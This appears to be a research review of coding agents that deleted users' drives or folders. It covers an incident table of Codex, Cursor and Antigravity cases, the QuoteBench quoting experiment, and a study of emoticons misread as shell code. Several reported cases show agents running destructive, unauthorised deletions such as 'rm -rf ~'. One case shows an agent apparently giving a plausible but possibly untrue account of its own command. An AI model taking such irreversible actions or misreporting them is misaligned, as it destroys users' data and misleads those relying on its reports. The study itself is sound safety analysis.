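|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, F: drive, February 2026 | Python's temporary "pycache" folders | PowerShell script calling `cmd /c` and `rmdir`, with `\"` | Contents of the drive, including projects and Docker data; backups restored some | None in the press accounts |
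| Codex, E: drive, undated | Test folder `qa,comma` | `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"qa,comma\""` | Almost the whole workspace | Passed on for investigation |
| Cursor, C: drive, 13 May 2026 | A project subfolder | `cmd /c "rd /s /q \"<path>\""` | About 250 GB; websites, keys and database services damaged | Asked for the exact command; said engineers were working on safeguards |
| Cursor, C: drive, 15 June 2026 | Empty desktop folder | `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"<path>\""` | About 200 GB | Known behaviour; no date for a fix |
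| Cursor, D: drive, mid-2026 | One add-on folder of the image program ComfyUI | `rmdir /s /q`, rest not given | ComfyUI, games and other files | Said the path can collapse to the drive root; no date |
| Cursor, user profile, mid-2026 | Project subfolder `tools/conedison` | `cmd /c rmdir /s /q` with a quoted path | Most of the user's profile, including documents and projects | Working on safer defaults; no date |
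| Cursor, D: drive, 28 July 2026 | Temporary folder | `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"<path>\""` | About 210,000 deletions | Known pattern; no date |
| Cursor, D: drive, around September 2026 | Files downloaded during the session | `rmdir /s /q` from PowerShell through cmd, rest not given | About 80 GB | Linked to an existing bug; no date |

The deleted files did not go to the Recycle Bin, which made recovery hard. Cursor's staff mostly advised users to turn off automatic execution and approve destructive commands by hand.

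On 19 March 2026, *add specific tool guidance for Windows destructive commands* (iceweasel-oai, 2026) added safety rules to the descriptions of the shell tools in OpenAI's Codex. Under these rules, the model should use one shell from start to finish when deleting or moving files, preferably with PowerShell's own commands, and should check the full path of the target before any recursive deletion. The rules depend on the model following them, because the shell itself still accepts the dangerous command.

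Cursor's replies changed little over the year. By May 2026, its staff were saying that they tracked similar Windows reports internally as *Critical incident* records. They still had no date for a fix in the last case in the table.

### Deletions with another cause, or none established

The best-known deletion of this kind does not belong in the table because its cause can't be determined without the original command. In late 2025, Antigravity, Google's coding platform, emptied the D: drive of a photographer who was building a program to sort pictures. How-To Geek's *Google Antigravity IDE deleted someone's entire drive* (2025) attributes the loss to a path parsing error, but that diagnosis comes from the agent's own review of its logs. The article gives the command as `rmdir /s /q d:\`. If the agent wrote exactly that, it named the whole drive as the target, and the deletion didn't require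 a quoting error. If the command is only the agent's description of the result, we can learn little from it about how the deletion happened.

A later Antigravity case has the same weakness. A user who lost the contents of a C: drive on 21 July 2026 posted the agent's apology in the thread *CRITICAL BUG*. The apology gives the command as `rmdir /s /q \`, which is what a badly escaped path would leave. But a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, and the thread contains no log and no reply from Google.

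Some reports suggest other causes. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-5.6 deletions, which Willison quotes, involved the `HOME` variable. A Mac user later reported on OpenAI's forum that the contents of their Documents folder had disappeared on 22 September 2026. According to the post, the session log contained no command to delete them, and the Trash had changed five seconds before the Codex app started its first thread.

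Another post in that thread contains a command that deleted too much on an X: drive, with plain quotation marks around both the command and the path. As written, the command would break the path at its spaces and would not produce a lone backslash. However, the forum formats posts with Markdown, which removes a backslash before a quotation mark outside a code block, so the command that ran may have had the same `\"` as the others.

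### What the reports cannot show

These reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because most people who post have lost something, and nobody outside the companies knows how many deletion commands agents have run on Windows without harm. More posts in one month could mean more failures, more users or more attention to the subject.

The reports also influence one another. The three press accounts of the F: drive all go back to one Reddit post. Users in forum threads often say that "the same thing" happened to them, and Cursor's staff suggested the quoting explanation in the ComfyUI case before seeing the exact command. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a long thread that began in March 2026, users describe losses of 370 and 700 GB, mostly without commands or logs. One explained that the deletion had also removed the chat history and possibly the logs. Counting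 all of these as escaping errors would exaggerate the problem.

Other gaps would make the count too low. Some users never post, and others may not connect missing files with an agent's clean-up. Cursor's table of files deleted by the agent left out the June case because it records only deletions made through the file tool and inside Git projects.

The logged commands are better evidence of how these deletions happen than of how often they happen. In Windows PowerShell, the quoting in the June command goes wrong every time, so a single complete log is enough to show how a command meant to delete a folder can target the whole drive instead. Finding out how often agents write such commands would require searching the vendors' records of all agent commands, including those that a user or a sandbox stopped.

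## An experiment that adds one parser to the command path

The log of a failed command rarely shows whether the model wrote a bad command or a later parser broke a good one. The Cursor command that emptied a drive could be described either way, because its quoting would have been correct in Bash. Telling these cases apart requires keeping the command fixed and changing only the parsers it passes through. Li and colleagues did this in August 2026 with QuoteBench, their test of Bash commands.

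### The tasks and the check

QuoteBench has 56 tasks. In each, the model reads a short instruction and replies with one Bash command, without an explanation or a code fence. It gets a single attempt and never sees the result. The tasks form 14 families of four, modelled on the faults in the incidents that Li and colleagues had collected:

- Five families are about text that must arrive unchanged: writing a file, writing JSON, making a Git commit, setting an environment variable and writing a heredoc.
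- Four are about names and arguments: passing arguments to a program, handling awkward file names, finding files by pattern and renaming files in bulk.
- Three put a small language inside the command: counting matches with `grep`, replacing text with `sed` and looking up a field in a table.
- Two send a command or a heredoc through a second shell that stands in for a remote server.

In 42 of the tasks, the text or the file names contain characters that some parser treats as instructions. The researchers call these tasks hostile, although there is no attacker. The other 14 are controls with ordinary content.

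Each command runs in a fresh copy of the task's folder and has 15 seconds to finish. A checking program then compares the final state with the correct one, and a single wrong byte or leftover file fails the task. Li and colleagues tested the checker by spoiling correct results in 197 ways, such as deleting a file or changing one byte, and it rejected all 197.

### One reply on two paths

The file-writing task that mixes backticks, quotation marks and `$(pwd)` is typical of the hostile ones. A cut-down version with only the backticks is enough to show the design. Suppose `note.txt` has to contain this line:

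```
Run `date` first
```

A correct reply is:

```
echo 'Run `date` first' > note.txt
```

On the direct path, the harness passes this reply to Bash as a complete argument. Bash parses it only once, the single quotes keep the backticks literal, and the file has the correct contents.

On the nested path, the harness puts the same reply between double quotes, escapes nothing, and gives the whole line to an outer Bash:

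```
bash -c "echo 'Run `date` first' > note.txt"
```

The outer Bash treats single quotes inside double quotes as ordinary characters, so it still runs `date`. It passes the result to the inner Bash, which writes "Run Sat Dec 5 14:02:11 UTC 2026 first" into the file and returns zero.

A model that has read about this wrapper can allow for it by putting a backslash before each backtick:

```
echo 'Run \`date\` first' > note.txt
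```

The outer Bash removes the backslashes, so the inner one receives the correct command. Without the wrapper, the single quotes preserve the backslashes and they end up in the file, so each reply is correct on only one of the two paths.

Li and colleagues used two prompts that differ in a single sentence. In the raw prompt, that sentence tells the model that Bash will receive its reply verbatim. In the other, it tells the model that the harness will place its reply, R, inside `bash -c "R"`. It gives no advice about quoting. The researchers stored every reply and ran it on both paths without calling the model again, which produced four results for each task:

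| | Direct path | Nested path |
|---|---|---|
| Raw prompt | RR | RN |
| Prompt that mentions the wrapper | NR | NN |

An ordinary test would measure only RR and NN, where the prompt describes the path that the command actually takes. The difference between those two is the matched gap. To split it, score each pass as 1 and each failure as 0, then subtract RN and add it back:

```
NN - RR = NN - RN + RN - RR
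        = (RN - RR) + (NN - RN)

matched gap = transport damage + compensation
```

This is true for each task and therefore for the averages. Transport damage is the difference between two runs of the same reply, so only the added parser can explain it. Compensation is the difference between two replies run on the same path, one written after each prompt, so it also includes the effects of anything else that changed between the replies, such as chance variation.

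OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol passed 53 of the 56 tasks in RR, 17 in RN and 51 in NN. Adding the wrapper without mentioning it lowered the score by 36 tasks (64.3 points), and mentioning it raised the score by 34 tasks (60.7 points), for a net change of -3.6 points. Someone who saw only the matched scores, 94.6 per cent in RR and 91.1 per cent in NN, would conclude that the wrapper hardly affects this model.

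### What the wrapper broke

The main comparison covers eight models, which Li and colleagues queried on 31 July 2026 without choosing a reasoning setting. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed and the differences in percentage points.

| Model | RR | NN | Matched gap | RN | Transport damage | Compensation | NR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 94.6 | 91.1 | -3.6 | 30.4 | -64.3 | +60.7 | 55.4 |
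| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 89.3 | -10.7 | 28.6 | -71.4 | +60.7 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 89.3 | -7.1 | 30.4 | -66.1 | +58.9 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2 | 80.4 | -17.9 | 25.0 | -73.2 | +55.4 | 33.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.4 | 58.9 | -37.5 | 28.6 | -67.9 | +30.4 | 67.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1 | 57.1 | -33.9 | 26.8 | -64.3 | +30.4 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.7 | 30.4 | -55.4 | 30.4 | -55.4 | 0.0 | 83.9 |
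| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.6 | 14.3 | -64.3 | 19.6 | -58.9 | -5.4 | 80.4 |

All eight models lost between 55.4 and 73.2 points. Of the 415 commands that worked on the direct path, only 123 also worked inside the wrapper. The 33 commands that failed on the direct path also failed inside the wrapper.

The losses were not confined to strange text. On the 14 control tasks, the models lost 28.6 to 57.1 points, which is four to eight tasks each. Ordinary Bash is full of characters that stay active inside double quotes. Take a search for a two-word phrase:

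```
bash -c "grep "not found" log.txt"
```

The quotation mark before "not" closes the string that the wrapper opened, so the space after "not" ends the argument. The inner Bash runs only `grep not`, which has no file to search. A search for the single word "error" would have worked, because it contains no space. The common command `awk '{print $2}'`, which prints the second column of a table, gives the wrong output without an error. The outer Bash replaces `$2` with nothing, so `awk` prints whole lines.

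The results were similar when Li and colleagues collected two more sets of replies from every model. Each model's transport damage varied by 1.8 to 7.1 points. They also wrote 42 unpublished hostile tasks to rule out prior exposure to the test. GPT-5.6-sol and Opus 4.8 each passed 92.9 per cent of these on the direct path, but their pass rates fell by 73.8 and 76.2 points inside the wrapper.

The RN failures shouldn't count against the models, because the raw prompt described the direct path and the replies were mostly correct for it. The experimenters did the equivalent of changing a cockpit's or text editor's mode after the operator had acted. The models' own errors are in RR and NN, where the prompt was accurate. Those errors could be slips or mistakes.

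### What one sentence recovered

Mentioning the wrapper recovered between 30.4 and 60.7 points for six of the eight models. Qwen3.5-27B gained nothing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did slightly worse. In the repeated runs, no model's compensation changed sign, although Opus 4.8's varied by 12.5 points.

The NR results show that the six models had changed how they wrote their commands. When Li and colleagues took the replies written for the wrapper and ran them without it, success was 28.6 to 64.3 points lower than in RR. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest drop, from 98.2 to 33.9 per cent. If the extra sentence had only made the models more careful in general, their commands should have worked on both paths. For the two models that did not adapt, the success rate in NR was within two points of that in RR.

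Recovery also depended on where the dangerous character came from. Averaged over the models, scores rose by 50.0 points for writing JSON and 46.9 for replacing text with `sed`, about half of what the wrapper had taken away. In both tasks, the instruction itself contains the awkward text. Scores rose by only 15.6 points for counting matches with `grep` and 18.8 for handling awkward file names, and fell by another 12.5 for finding files by pattern. Li and colleagues describe the hazards in these three families as implicit. Recovery was probably weaker there because the model adds much of the risky punctuation itself, as ordinary Bash style, and nothing in the instruction draws attention to it.

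The wrapper also changed how some models ranked against each other. GPT-5.6-sol was one task behind Gemini 3.5 Flash on the direct path and 18 tasks ahead on the nested path with the wrapper mentioned. Four other pairs also swapped places, but the models in each pair were only one task apart on at least one of the two paths. Choosing the best model from the direct-path results alone would have done little harm here, because GPT-5.5 came first on that path with all 56 tasks and still passed 50 inside the wrapper, one fewer than the top model there.

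### More reasoning

Most of these models have an effort setting that controls how much reasoning they do before answering. Earlier in July, Li and colleagues had run the NN test at every setting. The table goes from the lowest effort to the highest and includes three Anthropic models that were not in the main comparison.

| Model | Tasks passed in NN (%) | Average output tokens per task, lowest and highest setting |
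|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3, 48.2, 50.0, 62.5, 94.6 | 835 and 6,960 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7, 91.1, 96.4, 100.0, 98.2 | 796 and 3,499 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 71.4, 75.0, 96.4, 92.9, 100.0 | 332 and 2,396 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 91.1, 92.9, 98.2, 98.2 | 362 and 1,073 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6, 92.9, 91.1, 100.0 | 507 and 2,757 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.1, 91.1, 91.1 | 5,267 and 6,308 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.2, 28.6, 64.3, 62.5 | 28 and 4,539 |
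| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1, 37.5, 32.1, 26.8 | 5,432 and 4,783 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.6, 28.6 | 20 and 7,489 |

Opus 4.8's pass rate rose from 39.3 per cent at the lowest effort to 94.6 per cent at the highest, and its matched gap shrank from -48.2 to -3.6 points. Nearly all of this progress was compensation, which rose from 10.7 to 64.3 points. Replies to the raw prompt were hardly more likely to survive the extra parser, passing inside the wrapper 28.6 per cent of the time at the lowest effort and 30.4 per cent at the highest (the RN results). Transport damage grew from -58.9 to -67.9 points because the direct-path score improved while the RN score barely changed.

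The same was true of the other models with a full set of measurements. RN stayed between 23.2 and 33.9 per cent, and no model's figure changed by more than 5.4 points between settings. Reasoning helps a model write for a parser that the prompt mentions, but it does not lead the model to guess that an unmentioned one exists. Even when the prompt mentioned the parser, reasoning did not help every model. Qwen3.5-27B passed the same number of tasks with reasoning on as with it off, although it used 7,489 tokens per task with reasoning and 20 without.

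These settings also complicate the main comparison, because an unset effort level means something different for each model. With effort unset, Opus 5 scored close to its result at medium effort, while Opus 4.8 came closest to its result at its second-highest level. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.4 per cent, lower than at any effort level, possibly because the main comparison capped its output at 4,096 tokens. It had used more than that on average in the earlier runs, which had no cap. Its compensation of 55.4 points may therefore be too low.

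### Advice and a different quotation mark

Li and colleagues added advice on escaping to the prompt that mentions the wrapper, to test whether models do better with it than with a description of the path alone. Sonnet 4.6 rose from 32 to 46 tasks out of 56 and Haiku 4.5 from 25 to 32. The strongest models changed little, with GPT-5.5 gaining four tasks and GPT-5.6-sol losing five. The weakest, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gained one task each. With one reply per task, a change of a few tasks could be chance, so Sonnet's 14 extra tasks are the only clear gain.

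The next test added a wrapper with single quotes to check whether the earlier gains from mentioning the wrapper came from one memorised trick, such as putting a backslash before every active character in double quotes whenever an outer command was mentioned. The new wrapper needs a different defence because the only dangerous character inside single quotes is another single quote. The results ruled out the memorised trick as an explanation for the strong models' gains.

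Each model wrote one set of replies for the double-quote wrapper and another for the single-quote wrapper, and Li and colleagues ran both sets through both wrappers:

| Model | Written for double, run in double | Written for double, run in single | Written for single, run in single | Written for single, run in double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 54 | 7 | 53 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 8 | 54 | 8 |
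| Claude Opus 5 | 52 | 8 | 45 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 | 11 | 23 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 | 11 | 23 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 13 | 20 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17 | 11 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 19 | 9 | 19 |

GPT-5.6-sol passed more than 50 of the 56 tasks when the wrapper matched the prompt and ten or fewer when it did not, whichever quotation mark came first. It was applying the rules of the parser described in the prompt. Qwen3.5-27B passed 28 in total whether or not the wrapper matched, so the prompt's description of the parser made no difference to its score.

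### A real remote shell and a JSON string

The wrapper is artificial, but `ssh`, the standard program for running commands on another computer, creates the same situation. In `ssh host "R"`, the local shell parses the text in double quotes, and the remote shell then parses the result. Li and colleagues ran the stored replies to the raw prompt through a real `ssh` connection from a container to itself. The loss was the same as in the wrapper for seven of the eight models and differed by one task for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also ran the replies that six of the models had written for the wrapper, and compensation matched exactly for five of the six.

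A further test replaced the extra shell with a JSON string. When the harness escaped the commands correctly, the six models in this test lost nothing. When it pasted the commands between JSON quotation marks without escaping them, the models lost 51.8 to 66.1 points, about as much as with the extra shell. GPT-5.6-sol dropped from 53 tasks to 21. Many of the pasted replies were invalid JSON, which at least produces an error. So an added parser does no harm if the software in front of it escapes the text properly, but skipping that step lowers scores sharply whether the next parser is Bash or JSON.

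### Wrong results with exit code zero

Another part of the study left out the wrapper and had six models write each command both as plain text and in their provider's own tool-call format. The format made little difference for most models. The effect of using tool calls ranged from a 10.0-point loss for Gemini 3.5 Flash to a 2.6-point gain for Opus 4.8, and none of the differences was statistically reliable.

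The 23.4 to 47.0 per cent of failed runs that returned zero come from this experiment. Li and colleagues ran each of the 8,736 replies twice, once with the standard Linux utilities and once with those of macOS. Of the 17,472 runs, 608 failed. A third of those failures, 203 runs, left the wrong result but returned an exit code of zero, so an agent that relies on exit codes would have accepted them.

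These silent failures make up only about 1.2 per cent of all runs, because the models rarely failed without the wrapper. The figures do not show what share of failures inside the wrapper are silent. The examples with `date` and `grep` suggest that this share depends heavily on which character the outer shell acts on.

### Two complete repairs and a weaker one

Li and colleagues tried two ways of undoing the damage. Both changed the harness and reused the stored replies to the raw prompt. In one, the harness escapes the reply with standard shell quoting before inserting it into the wrapper. In the other, it saves the reply as a temporary script and has Bash run that file, so the outer shell never parses the text.

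Each repair reproduced the direct-path outcome in all 448 cases, eight models with 56 tasks each. All 292 commands that the wrapper had broken worked again, and the 33 that were wrong to begin with stayed wrong. The temporary script did equally well on a set of 42 unpublished tasks with three models:

| Model | Direct path | Wrapper | Temporary script |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 8 | 41 |
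| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 7 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 30 | 9 | 30 |

Escaping in the harness is therefore a better remedy than telling the model about the wrapper. It recovers everything, works for weak models and doesn't depend on effort. A temporary script is useful when the developer doesn't control the extra parser, as on a remote server.

Using both remedies together would be a mistake. Once the harness escapes the reply, the extra parser has no effect, and a command written to allow for that parser runs as it would on the direct path. By the NR figures, if a developer fixed the harness but left the old sentence in the prompt, GPT-5.6-sol's score would fall from 91.1 per cent to 55.4.

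Replacing the shell string with structured operations was less successful in a small pilot. On 18 of the unpublished tasks, two models used operations with separate fields for items such as a file's name and its content. They passed 25 of 36 attempts, against 35 of 36 with ordinary Bash. Ten of the 11 failures left the wrong final state, most often because the model had copied into the content the markers that the instructions put around text to be preserved exactly. The Bash prompts used the same markers, so the markers alone do not explain the difference. The pilot was too small to settle whether structured tools are better or worse in general, and it tried only one possible design. It does show that models must still separate instructions from content when the shell is removed.

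### From the test to ordinary use

QuoteBench tests only quoting in Bash and leaves out PowerShell and cmd, where the worst reported deletions happened. Each model gets one attempt per task, whereas a working agent would often see an error and try again. Li and colleagues built the 14 families to cover known faults, so their confidence intervals describe variation among those families and cannot be extended to commands in general. A loss of 64 points therefore does not mean that 64 per cent of an agent's commands fail in practice.

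How often it happens depends largely on whether real harnesses contain an unescaped boundary. Li and colleagues inspected six public agent systems and found that they deliver commands in different ways. AutoGen, for example, writes the model's code to a temporary file. OpenHands, in the version they examined, splits the command into arguments and starts the program without a shell.

Yang, Li and colleagues measured the frequency in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026). They collected 47,828 shell commands that Claude Code and Codex had issued on Windows for six developers at one company, and reconstructed what each receiving program got without running the commands again. Claude Code's Bash tool had altered 12.0 per cent of the commands that contained a heredoc, a pair of backslashes or at least 1,000 characters, and none of the others. The altered commands made up about 3 per cent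 of all Bash commands. The usual cause was a component of Git for Windows that merges pairs of backslashes. Of the 663 commands that ran with merged backslashes, 80.7 per cent did the wrong thing without reporting an error.

Those rates may not hold elsewhere. In the sessions of two outside developers, the same check found changes in only 5 of 605 comparable Bash commands. On Linux, Yang and colleagues found no changes where the harness passed the command to the shell as a separate argument, including in a set of 161,214 Codex commands. This fits the QuoteBench repairs, since the direct path also passes the command that way.

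The Windows records also include 426 commands that Bash or Python rejected as malformed. In 306 of these, the agent had written valid text that the command path then made invalid. The agent still received each rejection as an error in its own command.

Yang and colleagues also tested QuoteBench's two methods, running the command from a temporary file and describing the path to the model, on three Windows paths that alter commands. Both did worse overall. The temporary file revealed only 51 of the 137 failures that the paths had caused, because it avoids only the harness's wrapper. It found all 20 on the path where only the wrapper was at fault, none of the 48 on the path where PowerShell did the damage later by passing arguments to another program, and 31 of 69 on the path with both faults. Describing the path sometimes lowered success. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fell from 50 tasks to 36, partly because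 it began joining commands with `&&`, which the older Windows PowerShell does not accept. However, it is an older open model, and Qwen3.5-27B had also gained nothing from a description in QuoteBench, so this result is weak evidence about the strongest models.

Similar errors occur in agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed test for such agents, documents a harness for Gemini that turned an instruction to scroll down five clicks of the mouse wheel into 600 steps upwards. Part of the fault was that the harness treated a distance in pixels as a number of wheel steps, a confusion much like that over the "33" at Strasbourg. The same harness typed the name of the F5 key instead of pressing it.

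The published QuoteBench results stop at models available in July 2026. *ShellBench* (2026) covers newer ones, and its scores vary with the harness. GPT-6 Astra passed 55.4 per cent of everyday tasks in Claude Code, against an average of 62.5 per cent across harnesses. But harnesses differ in far more than quoting, so that gap can't be attributed to transport damage. Newer models will probably do well when the prompt describes the path, since three of the July models passed all 56 tasks in NN at their best settings. Progress seems less likely on a parser that the prompt doesn't mention. In July, the strongest and the weakest models all passed between about a fifth and a third of the tasks in RN, because a correct Bash command normally contains characters that a second shell will act on if they aren't escaped for it.

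## Emoticons and other prose symbols read as code

A user asks an agent to run some tests, and the agent creates a directory called `tmp` for them. Afterwards, the user praises the work and tells the agent to delete the directory, ending the sentence with a tilde to sound relaxed. In a Unix shell, a tilde on its own means the home directory, and the agent runs a command that deletes everything in it.

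Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) open *Small Symbols, Big Risks* with this example, in which the agent used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. They call the problem emoticon semantic confusion and compare the tilde to a "false friend", a word that looks the same in two languages but has different meanings. The study appeared at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026 as *False Friends in the Shell*.

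Here the model misinterprets the user's text before any command exists, whereas in the earlier cases a parser misinterpreted text that the model had written. In Tesler's terms, the user is the operator and the model is the machine that interprets the input. The resulting command, `rm -rf ~`, is valid Bash, so a harness that escaped every command perfectly would still pass it to the shell, which would delete the user's files.

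### Building the test cases

Jiang and colleagues started with a public collection of about 62,000 emoticons from online forums. They kept the 20,522 that contained symbols common in code, such as tildes, slashes and square brackets, and scored each by how closely its structure resembled code. Two experts reviewed a random sample of 1,000 and accepted all of them as genuine emoticons that could pass for valid code.

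The researchers then designed 21 scenarios, including deleting files, filtering a database and managing Docker containers. The code was mainly in Bash, Python, SQL and JavaScript. For each scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote five conversations at each of three levels of context:

- a single request with no earlier conversation;
- a request after a conversation that had nothing to do with the symbol;
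- a request after a conversation that had used the symbol in its technical sense, such as a tilde for the home directory.

Each of these 315 templates ended in a placeholder for an emoticon. GPT-5.1 checked that each conversation made sense and that its reference answer was correct, and 263 templates passed. Filling them with emoticons produced 3,757 cases, about 14 per template.

Jiang and colleagues designed the cases to be confusing. They favoured the emoticons that looked most like code, and they encouraged Claude to leave out the object of the final request or refer to it only indirectly. In one conversation about a Docker image, the last request is "Now remove" followed by `!o~o!`, which appears where the image's name would normally go.

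Requests that contain emoticons are probably rare. Jiang and colleagues surveyed 60 software developers, of whom 14 said they used emoticons when coding with a language model and only two did so every day.

### Counting confused replies

Six models answered every prompt five times, which gave 112,710 replies. Three were small (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini). The other three (DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-Coder and GLM-4.6) were large models with downloadable weights, which newer ones have since overtaken.

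A program extracted the code from each reply and checked its syntax. If it found no valid code, it searched for phrases such as "need clarification" to detect questions. It accepted code that matched the reference answer exactly. For the rest, Gemini 3 Flash judged whether the code would do the same thing as the reference and, if not, whether its side effects would be broader or different.

| Outcome | Replies | Share of all replies (%) |
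|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68,750 | 61.0 |
| Valid code, wrong, with broader or different side effects | 20,552 | 18.2 |
| Valid code, wrong, without such side effects | 18,984 | 16.8 |
| Invalid syntax | 3,938 | 3.5 |
| Asked for clarification | 486 | 0.4 |

The three kinds of wrong answer add up to the study's main result, an average confusion ratio of 38.6 per cent. Claude had the lowest ratio, at 34.2 per cent, followed by Qwen at 36.5 per cent. GLM had the highest, at 43.8 per cent.

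About 91 per cent of the confused replies were valid code. Jiang and colleagues call these silent failures, but they judged the code without running it. A command can have valid syntax and still produce an error, so this figure cannot be compared with the QuoteBench count of failed commands that returned zero.

### Shares that look like rates

According to the paper, file deletion was the most error-prone scenario, with "confusion rates" of 14.8 to 18.6 per cent depending on the model. These figures are the scenario's share of each model's confused replies. They can't be failure rates, because the overall average was 38.6 per cent and no scenario exceeded 18.6. An even spread over 21 scenarios would give each one 4.8 per cent, so deletion has more than three times that share. Some of the excess could reflect a larger number of deletion cases, since the number of emoticons per template varied.

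Multi-line commands in YAML, a format for configuration files, came second, at 13.2 to 16.4 per cent. YAML uses `|` and `>` to introduce blocks of text, and both appear in emoticons. But longer answers also have more ways to differ from the reference, with or without an emoticon.

The figures for context have the same problem. Single requests account for 43.2 to 49.1 per cent, conversations unrelated to the symbol for 27.1 to 31.6 per cent, and conversations that had used it for 22.4 to 26.2 per cent. The midpoints of these ranges add up to 99.8, which suggests that they are shares of all failures rather than failure rates. If each context had a third of the cases, the failure rates would be roughly 53, 34 and 28 per cent. Single requests would still fail most often, but the size of the gap depends on how many cases each context had.

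Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model that has already seen a symbol used technically can more easily detect when the user means something else by it. The earlier conversation may also help simply by showing which file or image the user is talking about. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of how coding agents handle ambiguous instructions, found that guessing instead of asking was the most common failure in single-turn settings.

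### No baseline without emoticons

The appendix doesn't include results for the same requests without emoticons. This is the study's most serious weakness, because Jiang and colleagues counted every answer that functionally differed from the reference as confused, whatever the reason.

Models make many errors on requests that contain no emoticons. Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, found that models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT families did poorly at turning plain English into Bash. The models chose the wrong program, wrote invalid syntax or added text around the command. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gave four coding agents the same harmless request to tidy up, and three of them deleted a file called `.env.old` without the user's authorisation. If such a request had ended in a smiling emoticon, Jiang and colleagues' method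 would have counted the deletion as emoticon confusion.

Leaving out the object adds another source of error. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) made programming tasks ambiguous by deleting a little information from each. They tested six models on both the complete and the ambiguous versions, a kind of comparison the emoticon study lacks. All six wrote correct code much less often for the ambiguous versions.

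The reference answers may be another problem. Each template supplied about 430 of the replies, so a single reference that was wrong or too narrow could get hundreds of good answers counted as confused. GPT-5.1's check reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Westenfelder and colleagues checked 224 instruction-command pairs from an earlier test by hand and found at least one error in 102 of them.

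Jiang and colleagues compared their automatic labels with human judgement on 100 randomly chosen cases. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This supports the judgement that the code was wrong or harmful, but it is not evidence that the emoticon caused the error.

A baseline without emoticons would have been cheap to run. Five runs of the 263 templates on each of six models take 7,890 replies, or 7 per cent of the number the study collected for about 500 dollars in total. The difference between the failure rates with and without emoticons would be the effect of the emoticons. A third version with an ordinary emoji in the same place could separate the effect of looking like code from the effect of any stray symbol.

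### Commands that contain the emoticon

The individual examples are better evidence that the confusion is real. In one, the user asks for the removal of `.cache_temp` and adds the emoticon `*-)`. Two of the replies were:

```
rm -rf .cache_temp *-      (GLM-4.6)
rm -rf .cache_temp*-)      (GPT-4.1-mini)
```

The models copied the asterisk and hyphen at the end of the command from the emoticon. An ordinary mistake about which file to delete would not have added them.

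However, the examples are less dangerous than Jiang and colleagues suggest. The pattern `*-` in GLM's command matches only names that end in a hyphen, so it would not delete the files they warn about, such as `backup-2024)` and `config-)`. In a folder without names ending in a hyphen, the command does exactly what the user wanted, because the `-f` option makes `rm` ignore missing files. Bash rejects GPT-4.1-mini's command because of the unescaped parenthesis and runs nothing.

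Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped the parenthesis but kept the rest of the emoticon. The paper prints the model's command in two forms, one with an asterisk and one without. The form with the asterisk would delete anything whose name ends in `-)`, such as `config-)`, although Jiang and colleagues consider the command less risky than GLM's.

In the Docker conversation, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini and GLM all tried to remove an image called `!o~o!`. Jiang and colleagues point out that an image with this name might exist, but Docker does not allow exclamation marks in image names. The command would fail with an error, so the image the user meant would remain.

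The asterisk does more damage when the model copies it into a command without the rest of the emoticon. After a request to remove `.cache_temp` that ended in an emoticon starting with an asterisk, GPT-4.1-mini wrote `rm -rf .cache_temp*`. This command deletes everything in the folder whose name begins with `.cache_temp`, including a backup called `.cache_temp_old`. Like the tilde in the opening example, the asterisk is valid shell syntax on its own, so the command gives no error.

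### The same prompts in agents

Jiang and colleagues tested whether agents would correct these errors by building two with GPT-4.1-mini, one in each of the agent frameworks LangChain and CAMEL. They gave both agents the same 105 prompts, five from each scenario. The LangChain agent failed on 80 (76.2 per cent) and the CAMEL agent on 71 (67.6 per cent).

These percentages are high because the researchers chose only prompts that had already confused GPT-4.1-mini on its own. Most of those failures persisted in an agent, but this doesn't mean that agents fail on two thirds of requests with emoticons. The apparent improvement is also uncertain, since a model that answers the same prompt several times will sometimes get it right by chance. The extra reasoning didn't help the CAMEL agent with `.cache_temp*`. The agent repeated the command and explained that it needed recursive deletion in case the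 pattern included directories.

### Step-by-step reasoning and warnings

Jiang and colleagues also tested three changes to the prompt on 210 cases, ten from each scenario. In the first, they asked the model to think step by step. In the second, they used ReAct, a method that separates a model's reasoning from its actions. In the third, they warned the model that the user often writes emoticons and that it should not mistake them for operators, arguments or code. The table gives the confusion ratio in per cent.

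| Model | Unchanged prompt | Step by step | ReAct | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 39.2 | 38.8 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 42.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.1 | 38.4 | 36.3 | 35.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42.5 | 40.5 | 40.8 | 39.8 |
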